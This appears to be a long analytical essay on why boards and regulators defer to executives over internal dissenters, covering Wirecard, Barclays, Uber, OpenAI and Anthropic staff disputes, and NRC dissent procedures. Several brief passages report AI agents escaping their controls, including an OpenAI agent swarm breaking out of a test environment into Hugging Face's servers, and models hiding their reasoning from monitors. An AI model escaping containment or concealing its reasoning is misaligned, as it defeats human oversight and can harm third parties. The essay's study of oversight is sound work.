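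ESMA's review covered the supervision of company accounts and left out the ban on short selling. ESMA had itself approved the ban in 2019, so it was badly placed to judge how far BaFin's public position had shaped what came later. The order of events fits reputational commitment, because after April 2019 finding fraud at Wirecard would have meant admitting that BaFin had asked prosecutors to pursue the people who had reported it. But BaFin's officials may also have believed what they said. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from it, and false rumours sometimes drive down share prices. Either explanation would account for BaFin's conduct, and the review cannot separate them. Dependence on others' work clearly contributed, because BaFin relied on the panel, which relied on papers from Wirecard.

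Barclays' board had much better information when it backed its chief executive, Jes Staley. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter, purportedly from a shareholder, containing allegations, some of them about Staley. He tried to find out who had written it. The bank's security staff searched on his behalf, with help from an American law-enforcement agency, but did not identify the author. MoneyAge's *Barclays Group CEO fined £642k* reports the regulators' view that Staley had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance.

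The board learned of the search early in 2017 and hired a law firm to investigate. That April it announced that Staley had honestly but mistakenly believed he was allowed to identify the author. It reprimanded him, said it would cut his pay, and recommended that shareholders re-elect him.

In May 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which share the supervision of British banks, each fined Staley about £321,000. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) records that its penalty would have been £458,900 if he had not agreed to settle early. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job, according to Private Banker International. Barclays also had to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases about its senior managers and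 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, the Bank of England announced.

Independent lawyers had told the board what happened, so information asymmetry does not explain its decision. Commitment might explain it, because Staley had become chief executive in December 2015, about six months before the letter arrived, so most of the directors who judged him had recently chosen him. But two regulators that had not chosen him also let him stay. The FCA notes that Barclays' whistleblowing policy then covered only employees, while the letter purportedly came from a shareholder, which makes an honest mistake more believable. The regulators ruled on the search for the author, not on whether the letter was true.

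Later events make the board's confidence in Staley look worse. In October 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The board again declared full confidence in him in February 2020, when the regulators' inquiry became public, and he did not leave until November 2021. The FCA (2025) concluded that Staley had recklessly approved the misleading letter and had failed to act with integrity. A tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in finance. The directors could not have had this evidence in 2017, but it suggests that in 2019 and 2020 they were relying on his account of his own conduct.

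### Checks that did not depend on the leader

| Overseer | What it relied on | An independent check | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's board | Management's reports and assurances | Question engineers and test pilots | Dependence on executives' information |
| FAA | Boeing's analysis and Boeing employees with FAA duties | Run its own simulator tests of MCAS | Dependence on the firm's data, with signs of capture |
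| Countess of Chester board | Executives' view of the doctors' concerns | Call the police | Dependence on executives' information |
| SEC | Madoff's answers | Ask the clearing house what he held | Lack of skill |
| BaFin | Wirecard's denials and a panel with few powers | Ask the banks said to hold the money | An earlier public position, with dependence on others' data |
| Barclays' board, 2017 | An outside law firm's investigation | The board made one | An earlier appointment, or a fair judgement |

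In the first five cases, the overseers could have made a check, without accepting the critics' account, that cost little compared with the possible loss. When the Philippine banks that supposedly held Wirecard's money finally answered the question in June 2020, they took only days to say that the documents were false.

Regulatory capture through money, jobs or friendship appears in these inquiries less often than formal models of regulation might suggest, and no inquiry established a personal favour as the reason for inaction. This is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because officials who share an industry's outlook may leave nothing in writing and may not notice the influence themselves. The FAA managers who overruled their specialists could have been captured, or could simply have agreed with Boeing's engineers.

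### A board that turned: Uber in 2017

On 19 February 2017, Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left the taxi-hailing company Uber, published an account of her year there. She wrote that a manager had propositioned her, that the human-resources department had declined to punish him because he was a high performer, and that her further complaints had achieved nothing. Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder and chief executive, resigned four months later.

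Uber hired Eric Holder, a former American attorney general, to investigate its culture, and the law firm Perkins Coie to review individual complaints. Perkins Coie examined 215 complaints. By early June Uber had taken no action on 100, was still looking into 57, and had acted on the other 58, dismissing more than 20 people and giving the rest warnings, training or counselling. About 37 per cent of the completed reviews led to action, a rate not far from the share of hotline reports that companies substantiate. The board unanimously adopted all of Holder's recommendations, the first of which was to reconsider Kalanick's responsibilities and give some of them to others.

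The case differed from others in that Fowler made specific claims under her own name, which investigators could check against company records, and many colleagues then came forward with their own. Outside lawyers also gathered the evidence and took it to directors, so Kalanick did not control what the board read. And unlike a warning about flight software, the allegations could be assessed without technical knowledge.

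The directors were also under unusual pressure. In the same months, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over stolen trade secrets, newspapers revealed that Uber had used software to evade city inspectors, and a video showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver. Investors had valued the company at nearly $70 billion and hoped to sell shares to the public. In March, the director Arianna Huffington was still telling reporters that the board had confidence in Kalanick. The board went no further than putting him on leave, and he stepped down in June because five large investors, including Benchmark, which had a seat on the board, demanded it in a letter.

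Uber is poor evidence that internal dissent leads boards to act, because Fowler's complaints failed while they were internal and succeeded after she had resigned and published them. The case fits Jenter and Lewellen's finding that scandals and investor campaigns make chief executives more likely to leave because of poor performance. It also fits the models in which overseers act more readily when they hold shares, since Benchmark stood to lose billions if Kalanick stayed and the company declined. There was no official inquiry, and Uber published Holder's recommendations without his findings, so it remains uncertain how much weight the directors gave the staff complaints.

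### How far inquiries can be trusted as evidence

Public inquiries follow disasters, so they do not examine false alarms. Suppose that overseers set aside 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are true, and that 4 of the 20 end in disasters large enough for an inquiry. Investigators will find a neglected warning in all four cases, yet each alarm had only a 2 per cent chance of being true. In the earlier example of a product launch, an outside review was worth its cost only if that chance was above about 6 per cent, so by that standard the overseers would have been right to set all 1,000 aside. With a large enough loss at stake or a cheap enough review, they would have been wrong. Investigators could not determine from the four inquiries whether the overseers were right, because the answer depends on the 980 false alarms that nobody examined.

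Overseers who believe a false alarm sometimes face an inquiry too. In 2014 a London detective publicly called one man's accusations of child abuse and murder against senior politicians "credible and true". The man had invented them, and in 2016 a retired judge, Sir Richard Henriques, severely criticised the police for their handling of the case. To know how often deference is right, one would need to count the false accusations that overseers reject, but those cases don't lead to inquiries.

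Hindsight distorts judgments of the cases that do get examined. The people who judged Boeing's directors, the FAA and the SEC all knew the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged before the event thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not paying. Knowing the outcome caused the difference, and advice to ignore it did not remove the effect.

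Searching an archive after a disaster has a similar effect. Kotz's staff went through about 3.7 million emails to reconstruct what the SEC had known about Madoff. An investigator who already knows Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme can pick out the six complaints that matter, but the SEC received them over sixteen years, among a great many others about firms that were honest or guilty of lesser wrongdoing. Large organisations probably hold warnings about most of the things that could go wrong, including those that never happen.

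These objections apply less to findings about what an overseer did than to judgements that it should have seen the danger, which depend heavily on hindsight. Knowing the outcome does not change the fact that an overseer never asked for the safety reports, or drafted a letter and did not send it. Inquiries are good evidence of how an alarm gets lost before it reaches a decision. To learn how often overseers wrongly set alarms aside, someone would have to draw a random sample of rejected alarms, including those that no disaster followed, and reinvestigate them without knowing what the overseer had decided.

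## Dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

There is less evidence about AI companies than investigators gathered on Boeing or Madoff. It consists of sworn testimony from one lawsuit, open letters, company statements and press reports that often rely on unnamed staff. Most of it concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's board believed the dissenters and dismissed the chief executive, who returned within a week.

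### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the president, as its chairman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty not to investors but to its mission that advanced AI should benefit humanity. Three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted for the dismissal, and none of them held shares in the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, cast the fourth vote and had led the push, according to Fortune (2024). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

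Sutskever described the background in an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. At the outside directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

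Directors in Warther's model wait for one another in the same way. Three other directors had left during 2023, leaving a board of six on which four votes were enough. The testimony is also the most direct evidence of capture in any of the AI cases, or at least of an insider's belief in it. A senior executive held back a serious complaint for a year because he expected friendship to decide the outcome.

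The evidence in the memo was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of what she told him with the others involved. He was largely passing on her evidence, so his warning added little independent support, even though two senior executives seemed to be raising the alarm. Murati told staff in 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman, had only answered directors who asked, and had not supported the dismissal. The directors could have questioned the people in the screenshots, but that would have risked alerting Altman.

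Brockman resigned within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). By Monday, staff were threatening in a letter to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, including Murati and Sutskever (The Information, *OpenAI's PR Challenge*). Fortune (2023) attributes the board's defeat to this threat, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board.

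The petition was weak evidence about Altman's candour. Hardly any signatories had seen the memo, and they had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. His dismissal put that deal at risk.

The threat to move to Microsoft changed what the directors could achieve. If Altman and his staff left, they could continue the same work at a company the board had no power over. Dismissing him would then avert little of whatever danger the directors saw, just as delaying a launch averts little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous product. Even a director who believed the whole memo therefore had reason to give way. Sutskever testified, however, that Toner thought allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

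None of the explanations for excessive deference fits this board, which had information from outside the chief executive's control and acted on it. But the board could not sustain its decision. The directors had the legal power to dismiss anyone, but the company's value lay in people who could leave together. Landier and colleagues' point that a decision-maker depends on willing staff applied to the board as well as the chief executive.

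The board also made mistakes that a better-prepared one might have avoided. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, that the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A detailed public explanation might have persuaded some staff, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer, so even a careful board might eventually have lost.

### The new directors' reply to the old ones

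Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the board's decision, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board and said he should have handled his dispute with one former director "with more grace and care".

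In *The Economist* that May, Toner and McCauley wrote that several senior leaders had told the old board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", and complained that OpenAI had published few specifics to support the review's conclusion. Toner added in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account, relied on the WilmerHale review, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

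The review does not settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman. It addressed whether his conduct required removal, but a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct. The new directors' experience with Altman is also weak evidence about the old directors' complaint, because an executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the people who replaced his accusers.

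Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that returned Altman to office. Deciding that the old board was right would have undermined the settlement that gave them their seats, which is a strong form of reputational commitment. Capture would lead to the same reply, because Altman's side had helped negotiate who would join. But the new directors had seen the full report, which neither their critics nor the public had, and they may have been right. Their reply fits all three accounts, and only publishing the lawyers' evidence would help much in choosing between them.

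The old board clearly alleged information asymmetry. According to *Neuron Makers*, the board said in its dismissal announcement that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". On this account, the directors dismissed him partly because they could not oversee someone they depended on for information.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In a podcast interview in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account of his dismissal from OpenAI, where he had worked on Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023, he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said that management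 was angry that the board had seen it, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said a manager told him he was being fired rather than warned again because of the security memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

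The board could have checked Aschenbrenner's warning without relying on him or on management, by hiring a security firm to test the company's defences. The public record does not show how the directors who received the memo responded. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and cited his security expertise. The board may have taken the problem seriously after management had dismissed Aschenbrenner, though nothing shows that his memo influenced the appointment.

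A company worried about theft also has good reason to enforce its rules on confidential documents, even against employees who think those rules are too lax in other respects. So the dismissal could have been retaliation, ordinary discipline or some of each. But if Aschenbrenner's account of the first warning is accurate, management had already punished him for contacting the board before any question of a leak arose. Other employees would learn from such a warning to tell the board less, whatever the reasons for his later dismissal.

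### Departures and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, several people left OpenAI and criticised it. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune reported. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure the same month and suggested that the company was sowing division among its teams. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's criticism. The timing suggests that the resignations contributed, although the company was also about to train a new model and had other reasons to want a visible safety body.

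The same month, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, although he estimated his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements.

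Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did, and all four of its current employees signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- give up agreements that stop employees from criticising them over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
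- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who make risk-related information public after other procedures have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important, but it did not adopt the four principles. The signatories had asked companies to change how they treat claims about dangers, without making a specific claim that a director could check, so the letter cannot show whether OpenAI's board would have believed them. The reversal over the agreements is better evidence of what makes a company change course. A journalist had published documents, the practice was hard to defend, and OpenAI lost little by giving it up. No account suggests that the board forced the change.

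### Staff pressure over political money

The next large dispute was about the political spending of Brockman, OpenAI's president. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums), campaigned against candidates who favoured stricter AI regulation. Brockman and his wife had promised it $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

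Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the fund. By then the Brockmans had given the fund $25 million. Staff also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one.

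On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which described the Brockmans' donations as personal and denied that OpenAI directed the fund. Some employees welcomed the statement. But Transformer pointed out that Lehane had advised on setting up the fund, and that the head of an affiliated group had called OpenAI one of its four funders a month earlier. The fund denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved.

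The statement did not end the protest. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that by July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports tighter safety rules. That was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had already paid, so it was more likely to have an effect through embarrassment than through campaign advertising. At the end of September, The New York Times reported that Brockman would not complete his pledge. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff for this, drawing on internal messages.

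That is plausible because the employees' complaints were specific and persistent, and the company needed the people making them. But Brockman also faced intense outside criticism, and he stopped only about five weeks before the election, when much of the money had already gone. The change over the Illinois bill may be the clearer success for staff, although OpenAI had also begun to argue that strong state laws could become a model for a federal one.

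The employees took their objections to executives, not the board, and the published accounts describe no role for the directors in the outcome. An executive can stop a donation or switch support from one bill to another without admitting to a mistake about the company's main work. The episode shows that staff can influence executives directly when concessions are easy to make, but it doesn't show how an overseer would have ruled.

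### A petition addressed to the government

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by AI employees, asked the American government to help develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask any overseer to act against an executive. The 1,171 people who signed it in July 2026 warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. They sought government help because, they argued, competition deters any one company from slowing down alone. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders. According to the letter by three dismissed researchers discussed below, 394 signatories worked at OpenAI.

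Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Their speed is unsurprising, since staff were not demanding anything from their leaders. The statement committed neither company to slow down, and its argument gave executives a reason not to act alone. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

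Some people in the industry believe that the statement had a greater effect than its wording required. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced pauses in training later that summer, a popular commentator known as Roon suggested on X that the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, though he added that next time the companies should act proactively. But the statement had been prompted by a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, and those incidents could have prompted the pauses even if nobody had signed it.

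When executives sign a statement with their staff, the board has no dispute to decide, so the statement is poor evidence for any explanation of deference to executives. It could still make later dissent easier. An Anthropic employee who asks for a slowdown can now cite the chief executive's signature, and a director can ask him what he has done to make a slowdown possible.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

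Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, at Anthropic and OpenAI. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he announced this on X on 8 September, citing unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI could do.

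Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Companies seldom respond to a critic this way. If the company's own specialist accepted the warning, lack of information is unlikely to explain why Anthropic continued. Coxon and the company seem to have disagreed about how to respond to a danger both acknowledged. Anthropic's leaders may believe that stopping would only leave AI development to less careful competitors.

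Lawmakers also responded. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that within days the letter had more than 100 million views and had united three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The article credits the letter with doing what ten years of hearings had not, though the summer's incidents had probably influenced the senators as well. Agreeing to support a bill is also much easier than passing one, and at the end of November Amodei was still proposing principles for AI legislation.

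Coxon used his resignation to address the public. There is no report of whether he first took his concerns to Anthropic's directors, or of any response from them. His case shows that a resignation can get members of Congress to listen, but not how Anthropic's overseers respond to internal warnings.

### Three dismissals and a letter to OpenAI's overseers

The best chance to compare a complaint with an overseer's response came a month later. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang.

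On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies responsible for safety at the company, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI responded the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not publish details.

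The researchers' accounts, from the letter and from posts that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected, are more specific:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that the company was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
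- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter states that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

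All three denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's newest model. They also wrote that colleagues were circulating a rumour about a leaked board memo, which nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

The two accounts conflict less over what happened than over which rules applied. The researchers accept that they had contact with outsiders and that Wang opened the email, but say they followed the rules as they understood them. OpenAI says the rules were clear. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, which might include things the letter leaves out. It may also have legal reasons for not publishing evidence about former employees.

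The committee could check the facts without relying on either side's word. It could read the policies in force on the relevant dates, ask METR for Korbak's messages and look for Wang's request to the IT department. Board members would know whether they had discussed Balesni's work with him. These checks would take days, and none would require the committee to decide whether the company's models are safe.

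The researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company and to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor. They also asked it to publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns and to clarify how they may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back, so the committee could have supported these requests while accepting that the dismissals were justified.

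OpenAI's management responded with its public statement and an internal memo, but neither the committee nor the board appears to have answered in public. If the committee also left its own inquiry to management, it returned the complaint to the people whose conduct was in question, which is one of the less visible ways of siding with an executive. But the committee may have made inquiries or replied in private, and its public silence alone is not enough to establish why it acted as it did.

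The case resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, OpenAI cited the handling of information, the employee said he had removed sensitive details, and the company denied that safety concerns had played a part. This could be a pattern of retaliation, or it could be what happens when safety researchers, whose work depends on outside experts, work for a company that is trying to protect secrets. As with the retaliation claims that hotlines receive, the written record could look much the same in either case.

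The dismissals are likely to affect later reports, whatever the reasons for them. Wang warned remaining staff that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next "without being told why". If they believe her, the committee will hear less from the employees it most needs to hear. A clear public rule about contact with outside evaluators would reduce that effect, even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals.

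### Staff fears and Anthropic's delay

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were hard to control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

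Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but it doesn't show what share of employees agree, and worried people have more reason to speak to a journalist. Neither company dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model.

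Six days later, Amodei announced a training delay in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He added that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay.

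The Axios report cannot have caused this decision, since Anthropic's spokesperson was already citing a delay when the article appeared. Earlier pressure from staff might have contributed. Employees had been debating the question internally, Coxon's resignation had made it public, and Hubinger had said in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But the passage announcing the delay mentions neither staff pressure nor the board. Amodei had also signed the July statement and published his own call for a slowdown in September, so he may have acted on a worry he shared with the dissenters, without needing them to persuade him.

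Nothing published so far shows that dissent played a part. Showing that would require something like a memo or meeting minutes from before the decision, in which staff objected and the plan then changed. The delay also gave the most worried employees only part of what they wanted. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

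### The cases compared

| Case | Addressee | Cost to dissenters | Leverage | Overseer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's memo, 2023 | OpenAI's outside directors | Lost his board seat | A vote on the board; evidence from senior staff | Dismissed Altman | Altman returned within a week |
| Staff petition for Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's board | None known | Jobs waiting at Microsoft | Gave way | Most of the board replaced |
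| Aschenbrenner's memo, 2023–24 | Management, then some directors | A warning, then dismissal (OpenAI denies a link) | None beyond the argument | Unknown | No change that can be traced to it |
| Toner and McCauley's article, 2024 | The public | Already off the board | Knowledge of the old board's reasons | Rejected their account | None visible |
| *Right to Warn*, 2024 | AI companies | Kokotajlo had risked his shares | Publicity | None known from the board | OpenAI did not adopt the principles |
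| Super PAC protest, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | None known | Valued staff; public embarrassment | None known | Brockman stopped paying; OpenAI changed its position on a bill |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | American government | Little | Numbers; executives' support | Not asked to decide; companies endorsed it | Training pauses followed, cause disputed |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | The public | His job | Publicity | None known | Three senators backed a bill |
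| Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, 2026 | OpenAI's safety bodies | Already dismissed | Publicity; claims that can be checked | No public reply found | None visible |
| Staff fears, 2026 | Colleagues and the press | Unknown; sources were anonymous | Hard-to-replace staff | None known | Anthropic's delay, with no shown link |

When staff clearly got something, their leverage mattered more than an overseer's judgement of their evidence. The 2023 petitioners could leave together. Critics of the super PAC and of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements asked executives to give up things the company could do without. None of the later safety warnings had comparable force, because a few researchers can resign without stopping a training run, and a larger group had already asked the government, rather than their employers, to act.

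Altman's dismissal in 2023 may also have made OpenAI's later directors more cautious. They had seen their predecessors lose their seats for acting on a warning without first securing the support of staff and investors. If so, they would defer to Altman even when they had good information and no particular loyalty to him. This is a reasonable inference from their incentives, but no director has said so on the record.

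The table includes only disputes that became public, and directors may hear much more than it shows. If Balesni discussed his work with board members, as he claims, at least some of OpenAI's directors were in contact with safety staff without going through the chief executive.

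## Procedures outside AI that oblige someone to answer dissent

OpenAI's safety committee did not publicly answer the three researchers who wrote to it after they were dismissed. Some government agencies require a named official to answer a dissenting employee in writing, usually by a set date. An agency can require an answer without specifying who reviews the objection or whether the disputed decision must wait for the reply.

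### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants. An NRC employee who helped write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence against it. Once the agency has adopted a position, almost any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), a non-concurrence has three steps:

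1. The employee sets out the objection on a form, and a supervisor comments on it.
2. The manager responsible for the draft consults the people involved and records what the agency has done about the objection.
3. The official who is due to sign the document reads the form, then either signs or sends the draft back for more work.

The process had no deadline of its own when the auditors examined it, and the document kept to its normal schedule. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, adds that the official could sign before evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason".

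A differing professional opinion gets a fuller review. NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written case and may suggest reviewers.
2. A programme manager screens the case within ten business days and may try to broker an agreement.
3. A panel, normally of three people including one from the employee's list, examines the evidence and reports within 75 business days.
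4. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within another 30 business days and gives written reasons.
5. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners who head the agency.

The deadlines were goals, and allowed 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total. The directive tells panels to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives, which makes sense when a panel can examine the claim itself. But the panel only advises. The head of the office whose position is in dispute makes the decision, and may have staked their reputation on that position.

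Filing a differing opinion does not suspend the disputed decision. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a case at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC approved, and agency staff filed differing opinions. The NRC's answer to dissenters is due within 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, so a 62-day permission could expire long before then.

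Staff at the NRC, which makes thousands of decisions, use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how often the outcome changed. The inspector general found in 2010 that the agency did not formally record its experience with non-concurrences. When Harrison examined the tracking data eight years later, she could use it to confirm complaints about delay but no others.

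Panels sometimes agree with dissenters. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) examined the agency's response to mistakes in packing and shipping radioactive waste at a plant in Washington State. The panel substantiated at least one of the dissenting employee's criticisms and could not understand why inspectors had accepted part of the company's own review. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, credits NRC dissenters with exposing the agency's errors at Columbia and at the Cooper plant in Nebraska.

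A non-concurrence can also reach the oversight body with the executive's recommendation. When NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to plant inspections, they attached a colleague's non-concurrence and the manager's reply, so the commissioners could read the objection in the dissenter's own words. The staff withheld both documents from the public.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

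Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault close offshore. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported in 2011 that this fault and two others nearby could cause shaking above one of the earthquake limits in the plant's licence. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until the company showed that their equipment met the licence's requirements under the stronger shaking. NRC managers replied that an earlier analysis of a larger fault, the Hosgri, already covered shaking of that strength.

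Peck first objected through the non-concurrence process, then filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed with him, the head of the reactor office rejected his case in May 2014, and the executive director rejected his appeal that September. The reactors were allowed to run throughout those fourteen months. The public learned of the dispute in August 2014, when the Associated Press obtained his filing.

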